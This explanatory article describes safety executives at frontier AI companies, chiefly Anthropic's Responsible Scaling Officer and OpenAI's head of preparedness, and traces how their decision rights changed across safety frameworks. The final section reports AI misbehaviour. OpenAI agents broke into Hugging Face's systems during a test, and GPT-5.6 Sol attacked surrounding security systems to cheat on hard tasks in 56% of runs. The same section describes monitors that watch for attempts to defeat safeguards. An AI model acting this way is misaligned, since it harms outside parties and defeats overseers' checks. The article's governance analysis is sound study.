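# Dedicated safety executives in AI companies

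## What a safety executive is and where the post came from

A safety executive is a senior person in an AI company whose stated job includes responsibility for the risks of the company's AI models. The post matters most at frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models that are at or near the most capable of their time. The most serious concern at these companies is catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or comparable damage, for instance through biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. Someone has to decide whether a model is safe enough to train further or to release. Some companies give one named person a part in that decision, while others leave it to a council, or to the chief executive and ordinary management.

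A company usually sets out the rules for such decisions in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what safeguards they trigger and who decides. The core rules take an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company should have certain safeguards in place before release, and if it cannot build them, it should hold the model back. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of their four headings is risk governance, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines as the rules on decision-making, responsibilities, authority and accountability.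 A safety executive, if there is one, belongs under that heading. The typical company also falls furthest behind its peers on governance. The median score was 20%, while a company that copied the best provision from each rival would reach 75%. These scores measure what companies have written down, which may be more or less than what they do.

### Three jobs with similar titles

Three quite different jobs have titles like "head of safety". One is the officer for catastrophic risk, who is accountable for whether the company follows its framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the clearest example. OpenAI's counterpart is the head of preparedness, though how much of a team still supports that post is disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains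 that the team remains.

The head of a safety research or engineering team has a different job from a safety executive. This person manages the people who probe models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests and build the filters around them. The work is technical and closely tied to the rest of research. When OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving in July 2026, the plan was to replace the role with an executive in charge of both research and safety teams, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026).

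A chief responsible AI officer runs a responsible AI office, a corporate unit that sets and checks rules for AI products on matters such as fairness, privacy and misuse. The office would typically check, for example, whether a recruiting tool ranks women below equally qualified men. Such harms are serious, but far smaller in scale than a pandemic. The title is a poor guide to whether the officer also handles risks of that scale, though. Microsoft has a chief responsible AI officer, but Stelling and colleagues gave the company only partial credit for an executive risk officer, because its framework does not clearly define what the post covers. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has an officer with the same title on the board that handles its frontier risks.

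### What the post may decide

The executive's decision right, meaning what they may do about a decision, is more informative than their title. An invented case shows how the four possible rights differ.

Suppose a frontier developer plans to release a model on Tuesday. Testers have found that it can guide a person with ordinary biology training through most of the steps of growing a dangerous virus. The filter that should block such requests fails one time in fifty. The chief executive wants to release the model and fix the filter afterwards, but the safety executive thinks the release should wait.

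| Decision right | If the safety executive objects | If the post is vacant on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The chief executive hears the objection and may release anyway | The release goes ahead with one opinion fewer |
| Approve jointly | No release until the two agree, or until someone above them decides | No release until a deputy can sign |
| Approve alone | No release | No release until a deputy can sign |
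| Stop | The release halts | The release goes ahead |

Under either joint or sole approval, a safety executive who has doubts can block a launch. The two differ when only the chief executive has doubts, because sole approval lets the safety executive release the model anyway. With a right to stop, the launch proceeds unless she intervenes, and nobody has to ask her first, so the right is useful only to the extent that she knows what is about to happen. It can also apply outside launches, to a training run already under way or a model already on sale.

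A company could give all four the same job title, and its published policy may not show which one it has. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. The version of Anthropic's policy they mostly scored, which predates a February 2026 rewrite, gave its RSO the duty of "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions", but they could not tell whether the officer makes decisions or only advises on and challenges them. OpenAI's framework is clearer. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides and may do so without the group, and the board of directors may reverse the decision.

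### Doing the work and answering for it

In the invented case, the engineers who built the filter and the testers who measured how often it failed did the safety work. The accountable person is whoever must explain to the board why the company released a model with a filter that fails one time in fifty, and who bears the consequences if the explanation is poor. One person can have both roles, but they are easily split. For example, a gifted head of safety research may have no say over the launch, and a risk officer may never have run a test.

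Banks and many other large firms separate the people who create risk from those who oversee it, using a system called the three lines of defense. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how an AI company might adopt it. The first line is the researchers and product managers whose work creates the risk. They are responsible for it, as are the managers above them, up to an executive such as the chief technology officer. The second line supports, monitors and challenges the first, and is led by a chief risk officer (CRO), the "single point of accountability for the risk management process". The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests much the same structure, with the research side reporting to the chief executive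 and the CRO's side to the board or its risk committee. The separate reporting line allows an objection to reach the directors without passing through the person who wants to launch.

In this scheme, the CRO is responsible for whether the company finds, measures and reports its risks properly. The head of research remains responsible for the risks themselves, and appointing a CRO should not change that. Frontier developers seldom say which of these responsibilities their safety executive has. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy, for example, did not specify whether the RSO owns all AI-related risks or has an advisory role.

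The 2025 profile allows a company to count its technical safety team in the second line. Schuett thinks companies should arguably avoid this, since such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. His caution also seems right because a head of safety engineering who judged whether the safeguards were good enough would be assessing her own team's work.

### From banks to AI companies

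The post of chief risk officer existed before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, but the crisis made it prominent. Failures of risk management had helped to cause the crisis, and regulators afterwards paid much more attention to CROs and to risk committees on company boards. The three lines of defense model spread in the same years. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% said that their organization followed the model. In 2022, he found no sign that the large technology companies or the AI research labs had adopted it. He also found no good study of whether the model reduces risk.

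A year later, he and colleagues surveyed experts about the idea. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defines "AGI labs" as companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and firms doing similar research, such as Microsoft and Meta. The survey invited 92 experts from the labs, academia and civil society, and 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They rated 50 statements about what the labs should do, from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2). One statement was that the labs should have a chief risk officer, "a senior executive who is responsible for risk management".

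Of the 38 people who answered that item, 19 strongly agreed and 11 somewhat agreed (78.9% combined). One person disagreed, three were neutral and four (10.5%) did not know. The mean was 1.38, excluding the "don't knows".

That support is solid but less striking than it sounds, because respondents agreed with nearly everything on the list. The average statement drew 85.2% agreement, and the most popular ones, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, drew 98%. The CRO came 27th of 50 by mean score. Civil society respondents supported the CRO most strongly (1.67), ahead of people from the labs (1.53) and academics (0.83), but the academic and civil society groups had at most 13 members each and the differences were not statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording pushed agreement up. The CRO statement didn't specify whether the officer could block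 decisions or only advise, which matters most, so two respondents could both "strongly agree" with different roles in mind. A separate statement, that at least two people should make critical decisions in development and deployment, came closer to describing a decision right, and 84.2% of those who answered agreed with it.

At the time of the survey, judging by public information, the labs had no chief risk officers. Within months, Anthropic and OpenAI introduced similar posts. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which included a commitment to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the policy as the first frontier safety framework from any company. OpenAI created its preparedness post the same autumn and published its Preparedness Framework in December. Neither company used the banking title "chief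 risk officer", and both tied the new post to catastrophic risk from models rather than to all the risks of the business.

Governments then asked for something similar, in looser terms. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced a set of voluntary promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed initially, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, and more had joined by February 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised to keep their internal accountability arrangements under review and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to that task, as quoted in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul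 Summit 2024* (2024).

The promise refers to roles, in the plural, and doesn't mention an officer. A company could keep it with a committee, or by adding a few duties to existing jobs, and most seem to have read it that way. Of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, eight scored zero for an executive risk officer. In the more recent White House Accord of 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia voluntarily committed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to oversee those controls, outside assessment, and a board committee to receive the reports. These four commitments, as listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, don't include a named officer.

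### Concentrated responsibility or a signal

One reason to name a single safety officer is that people feel less responsible for a risk when many of them share it. Schuett describes how a risk can go unaddressed because two teams each assume that the other is dealing with it. A single officer prevents this, at least in theory, because everyone knows who is responsible. Critics of the three lines of defense model use the same reasoning against it, arguing in a line Schuett quotes from the literature on banks that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Adding an officer when research managers already own the risk could just as easily make responsibility less clear. Much depends on whether the officer has the right to make decisions that nobody else can make.

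The rival expectation is that the title is mainly a signal. Symbolic compliance means creating a post or procedure that signals compliance while leaving the firm's conduct unchanged. Companies have incentives to do this. Schuett, who favours the three lines, lists among their possible benefits that a company would look more responsible, which might attract safety-minded recruits, head off burdensome regulation and help in court. He doubts that most outsiders would notice, except regulators and judges. He also collects complaints from other industries, including that second-line staff are too close to the people chasing profit, lack the expertise to challenge them, and see only what the first line chooses to show. Any of these problems could make a post ineffective even if it was created in good faith.

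The two expectations lead to different predictions. If a named person concentrates responsibility, the officer should have delayed or changed some launches, and the company should hurry to fill the post when it falls vacant. If the title is mainly a signal, the post can stay empty without delaying anything, and its powers will tend to shrink once they start to hinder the company. Outsiders can see vacancies and policy changes fairly easily, but influence over launches is much harder to see, because an officer who talks colleagues out of a bad release before anyone announces it leaves no public trace.

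## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since the first version created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. The company keeps old versions on its website, so outsiders can follow how the post's written powers have changed. The first officer was co-founder Sam McCandlish, then chief technology officer. Jared Kaplan, who was also a co-founder and chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, doesn't name the officer, so it doesn't show whether Kaplan still holds the post.

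### Six duties

In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the RSO is a "designated member of staff" who is responsible for implementing the policy. The officer's duties include the following:

1. proposing changes to the policy when needed
2. approving "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
3. reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy
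4. overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
5. receiving and addressing reports that someone may have broken the policy
6. making judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

The contract reviews matter because other companies also sell Anthropic's models. If a cloud provider offered the models without the filters that block questions about weapons, the filters on Anthropic's own website would do little good. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) therefore promised that its contracts would require these partners to use the same or similar safety measures.

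How the policy is interpreted can determine what Anthropic has to do. For example, Anthropic must publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. The policy doesn't put a number on "significantly", so someone has to decide whether a given model qualifies, and the sixth duty makes the RSO the obvious person.

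The RSO can also force an outside review of Anthropic's risk findings, but only when they cover a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. If the RSO judges that the passages withheld from the published version keep outsiders from assessing the risk, at least one independent reviewer must receive a nearly complete copy and comment on it publicly. The RSO needs nobody's agreement for this. The chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body intended to be financially disinterested that elects part of the board, can make the same judgment. The weak point is the threshold, which Anthropic revised in versions 3.1 and 3.4 and admits is hard to define.

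### The path of a Risk Report

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, its safeguards against those dangers, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The Responsible Scaling Officer's approval power is clearest in how the company produces these reports.

Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write a draft. They examine, for instance, how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon and whether it could sabotage the company's research. Anthropic then asks for internal feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and usually also consults trusted outsiders. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required "separate internal reviewers" for this step. Version 3.4 does not, so people close to the drafting may now supply the feedback.

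The report and the feedback then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the RSO, who together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. Stelling and colleagues were unsure how much say the RSO has, but for Risk Reports, at least, the wording leaves little doubt that the officer approves jointly with the chief executive.

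The two executives must promptly share their decision with the board and the LTBT, along with the report and the internal feedback, so directors and trustees usually learn of a decision after it is final.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must both explicitly approve the Risk Report in one case, when an argument about what Anthropic calls marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead. If a rival already sells a model that gives a would-be attacker most of the help that Anthropic's next model would, Anthropic could argue that its own release adds little danger, even if the total danger from all such models is high. Every company can make this argument about the others, which is a good reason to be wary of it. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company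 has done to alert the public and press for regulation.

This is the policy's strongest check on the two executives, but Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major role. If the chief executive and the RSO decide, they also control whether the board and the trust get to vote. The directors and trustees would still receive the report afterwards and could object.

Risk Reports also aren't timed to launches, so Anthropic may release several models between one report and the next. When one of them is significantly more capable than its predecessors, the company must publish an analysis of its risks, but the policy doesn't require any specific person to approve that analysis. For some models that Anthropic uses only internally, the next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to use them and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The detailed approval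 procedure applies to these periodic reports. At a launch between reports, the RSO's power comes from the general duty to approve "relevant" decisions, a term Anthropic has not defined.

### What the policy leaves open

If the chief executive wants to approve a Risk Report and the RSO refuses, the plans ought to stop because both must approve, but Anthropic doesn't set out what happens next. The board could presumably settle the dispute, since an executive normally answers to the directors, but no rule requires the dispute to go to them. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2 (2025), has the same gap. In a footnote, the company promised to resolve ambiguities according to the judgment of the RSO "or" the CEO, without saying whose judgment applies if they disagree.

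The policy also does not specify who appoints the RSO, who can remove one, or how long one serves. These omissions matter more than the missing tie-break. The published text is compatible with the chief executive being able to replace the officer at will, in which case a refusal would last only as long as the chief executive tolerated it. It is also compatible with requiring a board vote for removal, which would let the officer hold to a refusal more firmly.

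Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy commits Anthropic to "maintain the position" but has no rule for a vacancy, and it mentions neither a deputy nor a deadline for filling the post. On a strict reading, no Risk Report could be approved without an RSO, which would give the company a reason to appoint one quickly. If it were in a hurry, it might instead name a temporary officer the same day, since any member of staff is eligible.

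Anthropic's policy defines independence in much more detail for the external reviewers of its Risk Reports than for the RSO. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and the LTBT must approve their selection. The policy has no comparable conditions for the RSO.

### From monitor to joint decision-maker

The RSO had a smaller job in 2023. Under version 1.0, the officer had to make sure the company kept its commitments and report to the board and the LTBT each quarter, noting any deficiencies. Anthropic gave the officer no stated right to approve anything. The same document doesn't mention the RSO in its procedure for what to do if the company discovers, during training, that a model has already passed a danger threshold. The procedure calls for an immediate meeting of people including the chief executive and the head of information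 security to decide whether to delete the model.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the RSO the right to approve in October 2024. The company also gave the RSO seven duties and a broader mission of reducing catastrophic risk, primarily by making sure that the policy was well designed and carried out. The chief executive and the RSO now decided together whether safeguards were good enough, and had to inform the board and the LTBT before going ahead.

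Version 2.0 also made those decisions harder to check. Anthropic had originally planned to run tests chosen in advance, with a fixed response if a model triggered them. It now required a written case that the model was far enough from the danger threshold, and somebody had to find that case convincing. Anthropic called the change "more flexible and nuanced" in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that safety measures now depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan", but conceded that the original policy was already soft because Anthropic could declare a test overly conservative after a model had triggered it. Amodei and Kaplan therefore had more power under version 2.0, partly because the rules constrained them less.

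By version 2.2, in May 2025, the RSO also had two powers that didn't require the chief executive's agreement. The officer could order a full assessment of a model that the ordinary rules would have exempted. If a model was assessed as just below a danger threshold, the officer could limit further training until stronger safeguards were ready. This second power came close to a right to stop training, but neither power appears in version 3.4.

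| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main responsibility | Make sure the company keeps its commitments | Reduce catastrophic risk, mainly through the policy | Implement the policy |
| Say over models | None stated | Approves jointly with the chief executive | Approves jointly with the chief executive |
| When the board and LTBT learn of a decision | No joint decision to report | Before the company goes ahead | Promptly after approval, unless they must approve it themselves |
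| Who tells the board about serious breaches | The RSO | The RSO | "We", meaning the company |
| If safeguards fall short | Pause training or delay release | Restrict release and further training | Delay promised only in certain competitive situations |

The 2026 rewrite kept the RSO's approval right but removed the officer's broader mission and personal duty to alert the board. It also removed the advance notice given to directors and trustees.

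### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

The clearest example of the approval power in use is from 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models. At the time, the policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to get ASL-3 safeguards, as all earlier models had needed only ASL-2.

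The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To stay at ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that a model was well short of this threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 was that dangerous, but it could no longer rule it out, so under the policy the model could not stay at ASL-2.

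Under the procedure, Amodei and Kaplan had to judge whether the evidence put the model safely below the threshold and whether the new safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. For misuse, the safeguards had to make it highly unlikely that testers playing realistic attackers could consistently get dangerous help from the model, and the company had to be able to find and fix breaches quickly. Its protections included classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. For security, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights, the files needed to run a copy of it, against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. It expected this to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. The company also had to check that the model didn't need the next level of safeguards, and to share the decision with the board and the LTBT before moving forward.

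In this case the joint approval served as certification, and the launch went ahead. Kaplan had leverage because the policy would have obliged Anthropic to restrict the model if he had found the safeguards inadequate. The public record of the procedure doesn't show whether he used it to delay the release or demand a better filter.

Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard eight days before the launch. Until 14 May, the only insiders the standard did not require protection against were those who were highly sophisticated and under a foreign state's control. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defined as people who have access to the systems that process the weights, or can request it. These are the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that a weapons catastrophe was more likely to come from many users getting past the filters than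 from a theft, and that few employees could carry out a theft anyway. This argument is reasonable, but under the policy the chief executive and the RSO both propose amendments and judge whether the company meets the standard. The same two people therefore helped weaken a standard they were about to certify that the company met. The board had to approve the amendment, which provided some protection.

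### The end of the promise to pause

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to make them safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described this promise as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic dropped the general promise in version 3.0, which it announced on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

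The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises delays in only two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies if even one serious rival is careless. Version 3.1 added a reminder that Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit.

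Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This could leave the world less safe. The company also says that lists of required safeguards written years ahead had proved too rigid.

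On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It also admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A rule requiring a pause at a threshold is of limited use if the officer can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

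The argument about competitors is weaker than it first appears, because the old policy already had an exception for that case. Version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Anthropic gave up its general promise because of a situation that this exception covered and that, by the company's own account, has "not yet arisen".

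Critics were mostly concerned with trust. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". He still expected the new version to have some influence on what Anthropic does, but he saw flexibility as its fundamental design principle. The change could also affect other companies. Williams and Freund point out that frontier safety frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

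The rewrite changed the grounds on which the RSO can refuse a release. Under version 2.2, an officer who thought a filter too weak could point to the ASL-3 standard and say that the policy forbade the release. The chief executive could dispute whether the filter was too weak, but not that a weak filter ruled out release. Under version 3.4, the decision depends on whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and competitors' behavior may be taken into account. An officer who objects is now giving an opinion on a very broad question, and the chief executive can disagree. The officer can also oppose a release that would have met every requirement on the old list, but in a confrontation with the chief executive, a specific rule is probably more useful than a wider range of permitted objections.

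### When someone breaks the policy

Staff who think Anthropic has violated its own policy can report it, anonymously or by name. Under version 2.2 of the policy, these reports went to the RSO. This was awkward because the RSO approves the decisions most likely to draw complaints and interprets the rules that determine whether there was a violation.

Anthropic's staff can now report possible violations to the RSO or to others, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct any problems it finds, keep a record and protect the person who reported. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, whether or not they proved correct. If a report is correct and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly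 and may also tell the public. Anthropic released a more detailed internal policy on such reports in February 2026 and posted an update about it in March. The policy lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation before they decide to report it.

These arrangements are better than the old ones, but they still don't specify who investigates a complaint against the RSO, and they have no special route for one against the chief executive. The quarterly updates go only to the board, whereas the officer's quarterly reports under version 1.0 also went to the LTBT. Anthropic also commissions an outside review roughly once a year, which covers whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were sound.

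The company has published one substantial account of its own failures, in October 2024, after the policy's first year and McCandlish's time as RSO. Anthropic listed four:

- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks in its test of how well a model works on its own, although the policy arguably required an amendment first.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best, or having it reason step by step.
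- In one domain, it hadn't designed the tests to provide the promised safety buffer.

Anthropic measured a model's growth in effective compute, roughly the computing power needed to reach the same ability with older methods. Tests had to trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level, and the company had to repeat them after every fourfold increase. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning would therefore still be below the dangerous level at the next test. If the tests did not reliably provide this sixfold buffer, a model could pass one test and become dangerous before the next.

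Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. That is plainly right for the three-day delay. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a test that fails to draw out what a model can do will make the model look safer than it is, and the RSO would be relying on that result. The company disclosed the problem in its internal report and began to track such gaps. Its remedies for the other three lapses included changes to the policy. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, removed the ambiguity about replacing tasks, and acknowledged that it couldn't yet predict buffers with confidence.

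## OpenAI's head of preparedness: what the post can decide

OpenAI's head of preparedness can advise on whether to release a model, but has no published right to approve or stop the release. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and the head of preparedness has no joint approval power like that of Anthropic's RSO. The company's main rules, the Preparedness Framework, don't mention the post in either the first version, from December 2023, or the April 2025 revision.

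### Who decides under the framework

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to rate its models from low to critical on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would release a model only if the risk with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and develop one further only if the risk was high or lower. A preparedness team ran the tests. Its first head was Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*.

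OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four ratings with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing danger, such as by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical when it could create a new kind of danger. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. The decision-making process stayed much the same, but the text no longer mentions the preparedness team.

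| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who measures the risk | The preparedness team | "Our team", not further identified |
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), through its chair | The SAG, whose chair has the last word within the group |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Who can overrule | The board | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee can review decisions |
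| What reaches the board | A monthly report from the preparedness team, and the documents on each case | A view of the company's "processes", and any reports the committee requires from leadership |
| Head of preparedness | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The change in what reaches the board probably matters most for the head of preparedness. Under the 2023 rules, the directors received the team's findings every month without having to ask. Under the 2025 rules, the directors' committee can demand reports, but these come from the leadership whose decisions it is reviewing. A head of preparedness who thought the chief executive had ignored a danger would now have to hope the committee asked about it, or raise the concern through the procedure open to every employee.

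The Safety Advisory Group has a much better defined role. It approves the company's threat models, accounts of how a model could lead to mass harm, and decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model. Before a release, it reviews a report on what the model can do. If the model has crossed a threshold, it also reviews a report on the safeguards, covering how well they work and what risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes.

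OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Advisers are not well placed to resist a chief executive who can replace them within a year. In 2023 OpenAI promised to consult the board on these appointments, but the 2025 text omits this promise. It also doesn't list the members, although a company spokesperson said at the time that Sandhini Agarwal had led the group for two months.

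The board's Safety and Security Committee is more independent of the chief executive. According to OpenAI (2025), it was created in May 2024 and oversees major model releases. That September, Zico Kolter, a board member and Carnegie Mellon professor, became its chair, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee. OpenAI said then that the committee and the full board could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The 2025 framework lets the committee review decisions and the board reverse them, but it doesn't require either to approve a release beforehand, so the directors can stop a launch only if they learn of the problem in time.

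### A large job with a small say

OpenAI described the head's work more fully when it advertised the post in December 2025, offering up to $555,000 a year plus equity. The head would lead the company's preparedness strategy, including the tests for dangerous capabilities, the threat models and the safeguards. The head was also supposed to make sure test results informed launch decisions.

The head of preparedness informs decisions, which means giving advice, the weakest of the four decision rights. The head prepares material that others judge, although the salary and range of duties suggest a senior executive. The head develops threat models and oversees the design of safeguards, but the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) approves the threat models and assesses whether the safeguards are good enough. The head may well be a member of the SAG, or its chair, but OpenAI doesn't reserve a seat for the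 post.

Under the 2025 framework, the SAG oversees the rules "in partnership with the safety organization leader". That leader is probably not the head of preparedness, since OpenAI elsewhere lists a separate head of safety systems.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May to explain how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026), mentions the head of preparedness once, in a list of people who may propose changes to it. The list also includes the general counsel, the chief information security officer and several others, and the legal department runs the process. The section on who is responsible for managing risk names two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, and no individual below the Irish company's board. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details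 of how OpenAI decides on releases.

The rules leave one way for the head of preparedness to gain real power. The chief executive may designate someone else to make the final decision, and could choose the head, who would then approve releases alone. But the chief executive could presumably take that power back at any time, including during a disagreement.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

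In 2023 OpenAI published an invented example of how it would handle a model with Critical cyber capability. The preparedness team discovers a better way to prompt its models, forecasts that a model still in training will reach the Critical level within six months, once training finishes, and asks for an urgent review. The SAG accepts the evidence, the chief executive agrees, and the company may not continue training the model until safeguards are in place. The SAG then chooses the safeguards, the chief executive approves them, and the board does not overrule him. An outside auditor confirms that the safeguards are sufficient.

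A real case came with far less warning. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

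Under the 2025 rules, the test results should have gone to the SAG, which could find that Astra had crossed the threshold, find that it had not, or call for deeper tests. "Cannot rule out" best fits a call for deeper tests. OpenAI also reports in its governance framework that it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't show that they were under it. With Astra, it tightened security, paused any internal work that didn't meet the new controls and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. It didn't say who reached the conclusion or ordered the pause.

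On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Astra was one reason for the slowdown. Another was that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test that did not involve Astra.

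The same post describes the clearest right to stop an activity in OpenAI's account of the case. Automated monitors watch training and testing runs for behavior such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This right belongs to the teams that receive the alert and covers only the activity that triggered it. The description doesn't mention the head of preparedness, and by then it was in dispute whether the head still had a team.

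OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it formally designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws). In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

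On the same day, OpenAI declared that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, researchers gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first.

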